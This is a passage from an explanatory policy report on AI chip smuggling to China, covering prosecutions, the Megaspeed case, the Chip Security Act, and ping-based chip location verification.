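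The same conversion gives approximate quantities for the big American cases. The table includes the case against Greg Lui, a Californian. Federal agents arrested him on October 1, 2026, and the FBI alleges that he sold servers to the Chinese government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

| Case | Period | Alleged value | Approximate number of chips |
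|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper (Hsu) | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | 7,000 |
| Lui | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | 8,000 to 13,000 |
| Super Micro, stated diversion | Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | 14,000 to 22,000 |
| Super Micro, all purchases | 2024 to 2025 | About $2.5 billion | 67,000 to 109,000 |

Some of the Super Micro servers may have held the B200, which costs more, so the actual number of chips could be lower. Even so, a single network apparently moved about as many chips in a few weeks of 2025 as the low end of the 2024 range for the whole country in a year. That low end looks implausible, at least for 2025. The $510 million is also about half of the *Financial Times* figure, and most of it falls in the same three months. Either this one network supplied a very large part of the black market or the true total was well above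 $1 billion.

If smuggling continued in 2025 at the median estimate for 2024, about 280,000 chips reached China over the two years. The first three rows of the table total 29,000 to 42,000 chips, or roughly 10% to 15% of that. Counting everything the Southeast Asian company bought would raise the share to between 30% and 45%, but prosecutors have not alleged that all of it went to China. If smugglers instead moved 300,000 chips a year, those three rows would account for only 5% to 7% of the total.

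These shares count the chips covered by prosecutors' charges, and most of those chips had already left. The government physically stopped a much smaller share. Even if the $50 million seized in Gatekeeper had all been chips, rather than partly cash, it would amount to about 2,200 chips, under 1% of the two-year total.

In a smaller case, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Nvidia responded that data centers are so complex that supplying them by smuggling is extremely difficult, and that it does not support or repair restricted products. These obstacles may deter buyers of loose chips, but Nvidia's argument is less persuasive for the Super Micro case, in which the alleged smugglers sent complete servers.

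### Corporate settlements

Large companies usually settle. The table compares three settlements with the sales that led to them. Each penalty covers years of violations.

| Company | Year | Unlawful sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (disk drives for Huawei) | 2023 | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Cadence (chip design tools for a Chinese military university) | 2025 | About $45 million | About $140 million | About 310% |
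| Applied Materials (equipment for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC) | 2026 | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% |

Cadence is unusual because it both pleaded guilty to a crime and settled with BIS. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had put on the Entity List in 2015 for working on supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under another name and hid this from colleagues, which gave prosecutors evidence of willfulness that they lack when a company was only careless.

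The Seagate penalty looks weak because it was barely a quarter of the sales. But a company keeps only its profit from a sale, and BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit. The useful comparison is between the profit and the *expected* penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught:

an illegal sale pays if profit > chance of getting caught × penalty.

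If the penalty is twice the profit, a company that cares only about money will break the law unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is at least 50%. Cadence's penalty was about three times its sales, so a one-in-three chance would have been enough to deter it even if every dollar of those sales had been profit. At the civil maximum of twice the sales, a 15% chance is enough to deter a seller with a 30% profit margin. Fines can therefore deter large companies, but only if BIS seeks close to the maximum. BIS often has reasons to seek less. For example, it gives large discounts to companies that report their own violations, because it would otherwise never learn of many of them.

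TSMC does not yet know what penalty it will face for making dies for Huawei, but a company of its size could easily pay even $1 billion.

### Whether prosecution deters smugglers

A smuggler's calculation is different because the profits are larger and a shell company has no money to pay a fine. In October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold for about $900,000 in China. Someone who could still buy one for $300,000 would make $600,000, and the maximum civil penalty of $1.8 million would deter that person only if the chance of getting caught were above one in three. Probably well under a third of smuggled chips lead to charges. If prosecutions scare off some smugglers and the price in China rises, the remaining smugglers earn more, which limits what enforcement can achieve.

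Prison should matter more than fines, but sentences can be far below the 20-year maximum. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One case is weak evidence of what other smugglers will get, and Hsu and Sun admitted to much larger schemes. Still, a young broker who expects to earn millions might risk a sentence that short.

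Prosecution is also slow relative to a chip's useful life. Lui allegedly shipped his servers in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, so the buyers could use them for about two years or more before his arrest. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't recover the chips. Chang is still at large, and prosecutors can't reach the buyers in China. According to CyberScoop, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security has pointed out that a single shipment of advanced chips can cost more than BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

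Companies most fear losing access to American technology, but the government has found that punishment hard to sustain. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese phone and network equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened after President Xi appealed to him, and in July BIS lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, $400 million held in escrow and a change of management.

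## Megaspeed and the problem of the intermediary customer

False paperwork helped prosecutors bring most of the smuggling cases. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is a harder case because the sales to it appeared lawful at the time. It bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware for data centers in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect that some of it went on to China. By early December 2026, nobody had announced charges against the company, which denies wrongdoing.

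### What Megaspeed bought

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traces Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the Chinese central government. In 2023, 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore, which became Megaspeed. As a Chinese subsidiary, Megaspeed would have needed a license for advanced chips wherever it operated. After the split, corporate records listed its owner as a shell company belonging to its Singaporean director. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, so it could receive the chips in Malaysia without a license.

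Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware, worth nearly $2 billion. Most of it came from Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023, but Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips because it is an American company.

A larger total from Bloomberg, at least $4.6 billion, counts imports by Megaspeed's affiliates up to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Reuters' total of $13.3 billion counts contracts in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Those records include deposits, loans and data center agreements, so the total does not show how much hardware arrived, and the records do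 not show any hardware reaching China.

### From the first inspection to the Entity List

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. Officials then told Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian governments about their concerns, according to The New York Times' unnamed sources. The officials had no conclusive evidence that chips had gone to China.

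The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes a joint statement by Commerce and the Justice Department that describes the next steps. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The same month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.

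The joint statement gave no reason for Nvidia's decision, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (no relation to Alice Huang), explained it under oath before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He said Nvidia had tried to check its hardware at Megaspeed, which blocked some of the inspections, and that Nvidia got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

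Nvidia did not tell the public about the no-sell decision. Four months later, in October 2025, a spokesman told The New York Times that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed that week and found no evidence of diversion. The company confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months but did not explain why. In November, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

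It is unclear how completely the decision cut Megaspeed off. The New York Times found that its imports of advanced Nvidia chips had stopped by late July 2025. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says Megaspeed kept buying and has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed made later purchases through affiliates whose shipments the newspaper had not traced.

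In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked the BIS investigators for a meeting and said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed the contact. The investigators declined. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* reports that some feared a meeting could compromise the case because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. Commerce then paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request and handed over the case. The joint statement does not date the transfer, but a New York Times report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* dates the halt to late 2025.

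On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced chips. The six included Megaspeed's parent company, Speedmatrix, and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips.

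McGuire objected that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", which extends an Entity List restriction to more foreign-made goods, and said the listing would therefore have little effect on chips made in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS appears to be right about advanced chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already puts them under US jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the omission could matter for weaker chips.

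### Why a lawful sale can hide what happens next

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 servers with H100s in 2024. The table shows three things it might do with them.

| What the buyer does | Evidence at the time of sale | Apparent legal position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Serves Malaysian customers | An order from a Malaysian data center | Lawful |
| Rents the chips to a company in Beijing | The same order | Lawful, with narrow exceptions |
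| Ships the servers to China | The same order | Illegal without a license |

The buyer may not have decided what it will do with the hardware when it places the order, and it can change its plans after delivery. Servers still in their boxes can be a sign of smuggling, since smugglers sometimes show servers to an inspector before shipping them onward, but Jensen Huang testified that honest data centers also often leave servers boxed for weeks or months before installation.

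The rental business also provides an innocent explanation for payments to Megaspeed from China. In the Gatekeeper case, such payments helped reveal where the chips were going, but Megaspeed could receive billions from Chinese customers for renting them computing power.

Its records show how closely renting can resemble buying. Apex paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another entry records an order of 440 systems for $1.52 billion. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, so if the systems were of the same kind, Apex's deposit covered the full price of the hardware. Both deals amended an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex may never have intended to take possession. But a customer who advances the full price looks much like the real purchaser, and BIS said in November 2026 that such purchases by Chinese companies had needed a license since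 2023.

Nvidia is also several steps away from the final user. It sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to data centers and cloud companies. Jensen Huang told the senators that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Each seller may check its own customer without learning what the last company in the chain does.

Comparing a buyer's chips with its electricity supply is a useful check, because servers cannot run without power and cooling. Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with the capacity of its known data centers and found a gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The gap could mean that chips were diverted, or that Megaspeed had data centers it had not disclosed or had not finished building.

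### When a seller has to stop

Awareness of a high probability of smuggling is enough to put a seller in violation, even without proof. Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* quotes the part of the EAR that lets the government infer such awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts.

Under general BIS guidance, a seller can rely on what its customer says unless there are red flags. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for AI chips, several of which resemble Megaspeed's case.

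| Red flag | What reporters found about Megaspeed |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | 7Road split it off in 2023 |
| The end user's address is not a distinct place of business | Speedmatrix's registered address was a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign |
| The location of the ultimate parent is unclear | A shell company owned it, and most directors were based in China |
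| The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | Its imports exceeded its known capacity |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese | An employee said most clients were Chinese |

BIS published the list in May 2025, when Speedmatrix had already received most of its shipments. Some of the flags are also weaker than others. Many honest cloud companies are new, and before November 2026 most sellers thought that renting chips to Chinese customers was legal, so knowing about those customers did not mean they knew of a violation. The storefront and the missing capacity were more serious because they raised doubts about whether the servers were where Megaspeed said they were.

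A blocked inspection is stronger evidence, because the customer is preventing the seller from resolving its doubts. It does not prove diversion, since a data center may have security reasons for refusing access. But if the customer offers no other way to verify where the chips are, continuing to supply it looks like willful avoidance. The seller should then stop sales until it resolves the doubt or gets a license. Nvidia's June 2025 decision meets that standard for future sales if it came soon after the refusal and also covered sales through server makers. Nvidia's legal risk depends more on earlier sales, particularly those made after BIS passed on its concerns. About half of Speedmatrix's $2 billion in purchases came after September 2024.

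A press report can create the same duty if it contains specific facts that the seller can check. A bare rumor about a customer would justify questions, but not necessarily an end to sales. Carlson and Huneke cite *United States v. Kozeny* (2011), in which media reports about a defendant's business partner helped show that the defendant was aware of a high probability of bribery. The evidence also included shell companies and the defendant's knowledge of widespread corruption in the country. In October 2025, The New York Times described Speedmatrix's storefront and Megaspeed's unexplained ownership. After that, a seller could no longer reasonably rely on Megaspeed's word alone.

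Nvidia's defense is that others did the smuggling. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* quotes Huang telling the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also testified that Nvidia had complied with the export laws and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia can acknowledge smuggling and still claim compliance, because a later owner's smuggling does not by itself put Nvidia in violation of the EAR.

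*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) denies only that Nvidia supplied controlled chips to buyers that it thought were passing them on to China or would do so. A company can lack that belief and still be aware of a high probability that a buyer is diverting chips. The written denial also does not rule out sales to an honest server maker whose own customer is suspect.

Investigators will therefore need to establish what people at Nvidia knew and when. Jensen Huang said he learned of the government's Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 and first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. He had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026, while Nvidia was assessing her company, and did not report it to the board. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang testified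 that he gave her no sensitive information and learned of the no-sell decision only later.

Huang told House members that Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, was in charge of export compliance, but Teter denied this under oath, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls, and it now has software to track chips after sale.

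These reforms cannot fix another weakness of private bans, which is that a no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. Nvidia did not publish its decision, and a server maker that checked the Entity List before November 2026 would not have found Megaspeed on it.

### How much BIS can check

BIS has few resources for tracking chips abroad. Its entire budget for fiscal year 2024, which covered licensing as well as enforcement, was about $191 million, roughly a tenth of what Speedmatrix's hardware cost. BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad and carried out more than a thousand end-use checks a year. Those officers and checks covered every kind of controlled product, including parts that Russia or Iran might use in weapons.

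Nvidia's data center sales were roughly $115 billion in the year before The New York Times' report. At $22,900 to $37,500 per chip, the range used earlier to estimate smuggling, that is 3 to 5 million chips. The true number is probably lower because the sales include networking equipment. Still, if BIS had done a thousand checks on Nvidia's chips alone, each check would have had to cover several thousand chips.

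Megaspeed received few inspections even while under investigation. Public accounts describe two by BIS, nine months apart, though Speedmatrix alone received more than 200 shipments in a year. Inspectors also depend on foreign governments. Singaporean police accompanied BIS agents in June 2025 and later held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while seeking American help to trace server shipments. RedState cites two sources who said Washington gave limited cooperation.

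The joint statement defended BIS's enforcement record by citing 17 defendants charged in six chip smuggling investigations. It also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration, without giving the underlying figures. A few large settlements could account for such an increase, so it is a poor measure of how many foreign customers BIS can inspect.

### Criticism of Commerce, and its reply

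More staff would not have removed the main delay in the Megaspeed case. BIS put the company on the Entity List 26 months after finding the boxed hardware and 17 months after Nvidia decided not to sell to Megaspeed. BIS did not need to prove a crime first. It had stated in its May 2025 guidance that it could list some foreign companies even when they had not violated the EAR, and it based the Megaspeed listing on a risk of diversion.

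Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but "Commerce has the pen". The committee that decides on additions can formally outvote Commerce, but Bessent's account suggests that a majority has little practical power if Commerce does not bring the matter to a decision or publish the result. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

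CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported more serious allegations on the day of the Senate hearing. Four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm said that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025. One source put the number at 50 or 60 and said that leaders cut them back after meetings with Nvidia executives. The article also reported that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. Sources said the Super Micro case had begun at BIS.

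A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations of interference "completely false". Commerce says it followed regulations in handling Megaspeed, and that Kessler did not order agents to share information with Nvidia or tell them to meet its representatives. The New York Times did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the suspension of the inquiry. Civil investigators often step aside when prosecutors take over, to avoid damaging a criminal case.

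That could explain the paused investigation but not the late listing. Agencies sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known it was under scrutiny since June 2025, when BIS agents and police interviewed its chief executive. Commerce had also stopped adding any companies to the list. CBS News reported an 18-month gap before November 2026, while The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) dates the previous additions to October 2025, about 13 months earlier. Either gap suggests that the delay reflected a wider policy as well as the facts of this case.

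The Senate committee has asked Lutnick to testify on December 17 and authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

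## Tracking chips after sale: the Chip Security Act

BIS can inspect only a small share of exported chips, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported advanced AI chips have not been diverted to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version, H.R. 3447. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported that congressional leaders finished clearing it for the annual defense bill on December 3 with "minimal changes".

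### What Commerce would have to require

In June 2026 Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) covers data center chips and computers in the 3A090, 4A090 and related ".z" categories. It excludes ordinary central processors, most network switch chips and anything inside the United States.

Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism" when someone exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that is already in Malaysia and stays there with the same user and use would not need one. Commerce could accept any of these mechanisms:

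- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- "ping-based" location verification, in which the chip answers signals from a server at a known place
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce names

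Commerce could meet the terms of the Chip Security Act without any electronic tracking. Microsoft, for example, might only have to certify that it still controls the chips in its Malaysian data center. Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, has described the bill as meaning that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged".

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Step | Deadline | Date if enacted on December 31, 2026 |
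|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms | One year | December 31, 2027 |
| Commerce first reports on possible stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 31, 2028 |

The original bill gave Commerce only 180 days to require location verification. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Under the June version, the final rule "may" include this reporting duty, so Commerce could leave it out.

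If Commerce did include the duty, it could apply sooner than the original one. A company would have to tell BIS, even without evidence of smuggling, if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still outside the forbidden countries and a reasonable time for repairs had passed. If such a rule had applied to Megaspeed, with site inspections as the mechanism, a blocked inspection would probably have required a report.

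### How much Commerce could decide for itself

Under the bill, Commerce "shall" require the mechanisms, which would make them harder to abandon than an ordinary BIS rule. But the requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. If Commerce recommended yearly inventories for most customers, it might never have to require pings. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

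An administration that disliked the law would find it easier to adopt a weak mechanism than to waive the requirement altogether. For a waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not subject to the requirement. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

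Courts would be unlikely to make Commerce meet the bill's deadlines. The bill requires Commerce to propose a rule and consult the public, which ECRA does not, but it adopts ECRA's exemption from the APA. That exemption rules out the usual lawsuit for forcing an agency to meet a deadline. Congress would have to enforce the deadlines itself, through hearings, funding or another law.

The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply that information. The record could matter as much as the choice of mechanism, because an inspector who finds 900 chips in a building needs to know whether there should be 1,000.

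### How signal delay limits distance

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips because its signals often cannot get through data center walls and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Researchers favor measuring how long a chip takes to answer a server, an idea that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out in 2024.

The check has three steps:

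1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to that chip, and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

The signature identifies the chip, and the time limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The signal has to go there and back, so

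maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, an island in China's far south, is about 1,900 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to reply.

| Round trip from Singapore | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in Hainan or mainland China? |
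|---|---|---|
| 6 milliseconds | 600 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Possibly |

Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore, might take 6 milliseconds to respond instead of the theoretical minimum of 3. The calculation would then place it within 600 kilometers of Singapore, which is imprecise but still rules out China.

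A reply after 30 milliseconds is much less useful, because it could come from Guangzhou, or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested network. A fast reply can clear a chip, but somebody has to investigate a slow one to determine whether the chip was smuggled.

Location checks near a border allow less delay. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining delays in this way and suggests adding other checks for chips close to a restricted country.

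### What the check would miss

A location check does not show who is using a chip. If ByteDance rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the check will correctly place all of them outside China. BIS would still need the operator's customer records to enforce its November 2026 rule on remote access.

The check also works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network. It would not detect diversion during shipping or storage, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes. A missing reply could eventually raise suspicion, but legitimate data centers can also leave servers boxed for months.

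Pings would have been more useful against the replica servers in the Super Micro case. A replica has no chip that can sign a reply, so pings would probably have exposed the replicas without anyone visiting the warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using pings as a continuous first check, followed by video or site inspections when something looks wrong. They also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The owner would temporarily lose the use of the chip, though data centers already replace some failed chips every year.

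Random selection makes small samples surprisingly powerful. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips on its books but has sent 500 of them, or 5%, to China. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips include at least one of the missing ones is about

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%.

The same arithmetic applies to an inspector who picks serial numbers at random and tests whether those chips work. The inspector's chance of detecting missing chips depends much more on the share that are missing than on the size of the data center. But the inspector needs a reliable list of serial numbers to choose from, which is another reason for the bill's record of chips.

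Pings are cheaper than site visits. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 14 H200 servers on China's unofficial market in October 2026. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also found pings more cost-effective than inspections, and concluded that the best system would combine pings with a small number of inspections.

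### Tests so far

There is little public evidence on how well pings work on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" worked on Nvidia H100s, but they give no figures for its accuracy or failure rate. A successful prototype shows that an H100 can answer pings, but not how many false alarms BIS would get from hundreds of thousands of chips on ordinary networks.

Google already uses similar systems to track its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. This is evidence that a company can monitor chips in practice, but Google has no reason to evade its own tracking, and an export control must also work when the chip's owner wants to hide something.

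Because the check depends on each chip's key remaining secret, researchers have looked for another way to identify chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel used small physical differences between Nvidia-type graphics processors (GPUs) as fingerprints and re-identified up to 100% of the processors in small-scale tests. The results are promising, but a method that can tell a few processors apart may make more mistakes when it has to distinguish a million.

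### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built some of this technology into Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for data center operators that it announced in December 2025. Operators install a small program on their servers. Nvidia says the program monitors power use, temperature, errors, memory traffic and how hard the processors are working. The company released the service for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

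Location was a less prominent feature. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported an Nvidia official's statement that the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia also told Reuters that the service could identify the country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help against smuggling.

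On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require some foreign "neoclouds" to use the software. Neoclouds are cloud companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialize in AI computing. The software will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

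At that point the software covered more than 100,000 processors, about 2% to 3% of the 3 to 5 million chips Nvidia may have sold in one recent year, so most of its chips abroad are probably not covered.

The product is also weakest for the older chips that smugglers have often handled. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but Nvidia offers *attestation* (cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered) only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. An auditor would therefore have to trust the software's report more for an H200 than for a B200.

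Nvidia has not announced a penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips, as it did with Megaspeed, but it could also drop the requirement once Congress loses interest. The Chip Security Act would make a version of the requirement compulsory for Nvidia, AMD and other American chip designers. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

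### Whether tracking is feasible

The chip industry opposed the bill in March 2026. SIA (2026), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that complex security features could damage trust in American chips.

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

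Trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before it became mandatory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. That is a fair reply if the associations want complete proof, but it doesn't answer a request for a serious pilot. The June version would allow a pilot, because Commerce has 210 days to study the options and could begin with a few high-risk countries.

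The objection that pings are infeasible is weaker against the June version. That version does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, and Commerce could use inspections instead if pings performed badly.

### Fear of surveillance and remote shutdown

Foreign customers may worry less about accuracy than about giving an American company or the US government access to their data centers. In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained "backdoors", hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system, and Nvidia denied that they did.

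Supporters of tracking answer that a location check needs only the chip's signature and the time of its reply, and does not reveal what the customer is computing. Nvidia has published the source code of the program customers install, so customers can check what it sends. But Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a location check needs, including how heavily a customer uses its chips. A Saudi or Malaysian company could reasonably object to giving Nvidia that information even if it has nothing to hide.

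The June version directs Commerce to seek a way to apply the rules in countries with strict data laws and to consider whether chips with security mechanisms could qualify for looser export controls. Easier licensing might persuade some customers to accept tracking, which would otherwise inconvenience them without benefiting them.

A location check by itself cannot turn off a chip. Under one clause, the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or "geofencing" that stops a chip from working in certain places, but the clause does not forbid Commerce to require them under another law. ECRA's catch-all provision might give Commerce enough authority to do so, and after *Changji Esquel* a company would have trouble challenging that use of the provision.

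Some supporters want to go further. IAPS's 2024 report suggested regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted places, once chips had the necessary mechanisms. Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the license before connecting. A buyer that expects to use its chips for five years therefore has some reason to worry about later laws, even if it accepts the assurances in the Chip Security Act.

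## Two earlier restrictions written into statute: satellites and TikTok

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a duty that only Congress could remove. Congress has written restrictions aimed at China into law before. In 1998 it moved commercial satellites onto the government's list of weapons, and it did not give presidents the power to move them back until 14 years later. In 2024 it required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to give up control of the app's American business or see the app banned, but the ban was not enforced when it took effect.

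### How satellites became munitions

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese Long March rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. Engineers from the satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the failures. Critics in Congress objected that their help could improve China's missiles, since satellite launchers and ballistic missiles use much of the same technology. President Clinton had moved satellite licensing from the State Department, which controls weapons, to the Commerce Department in 1996.

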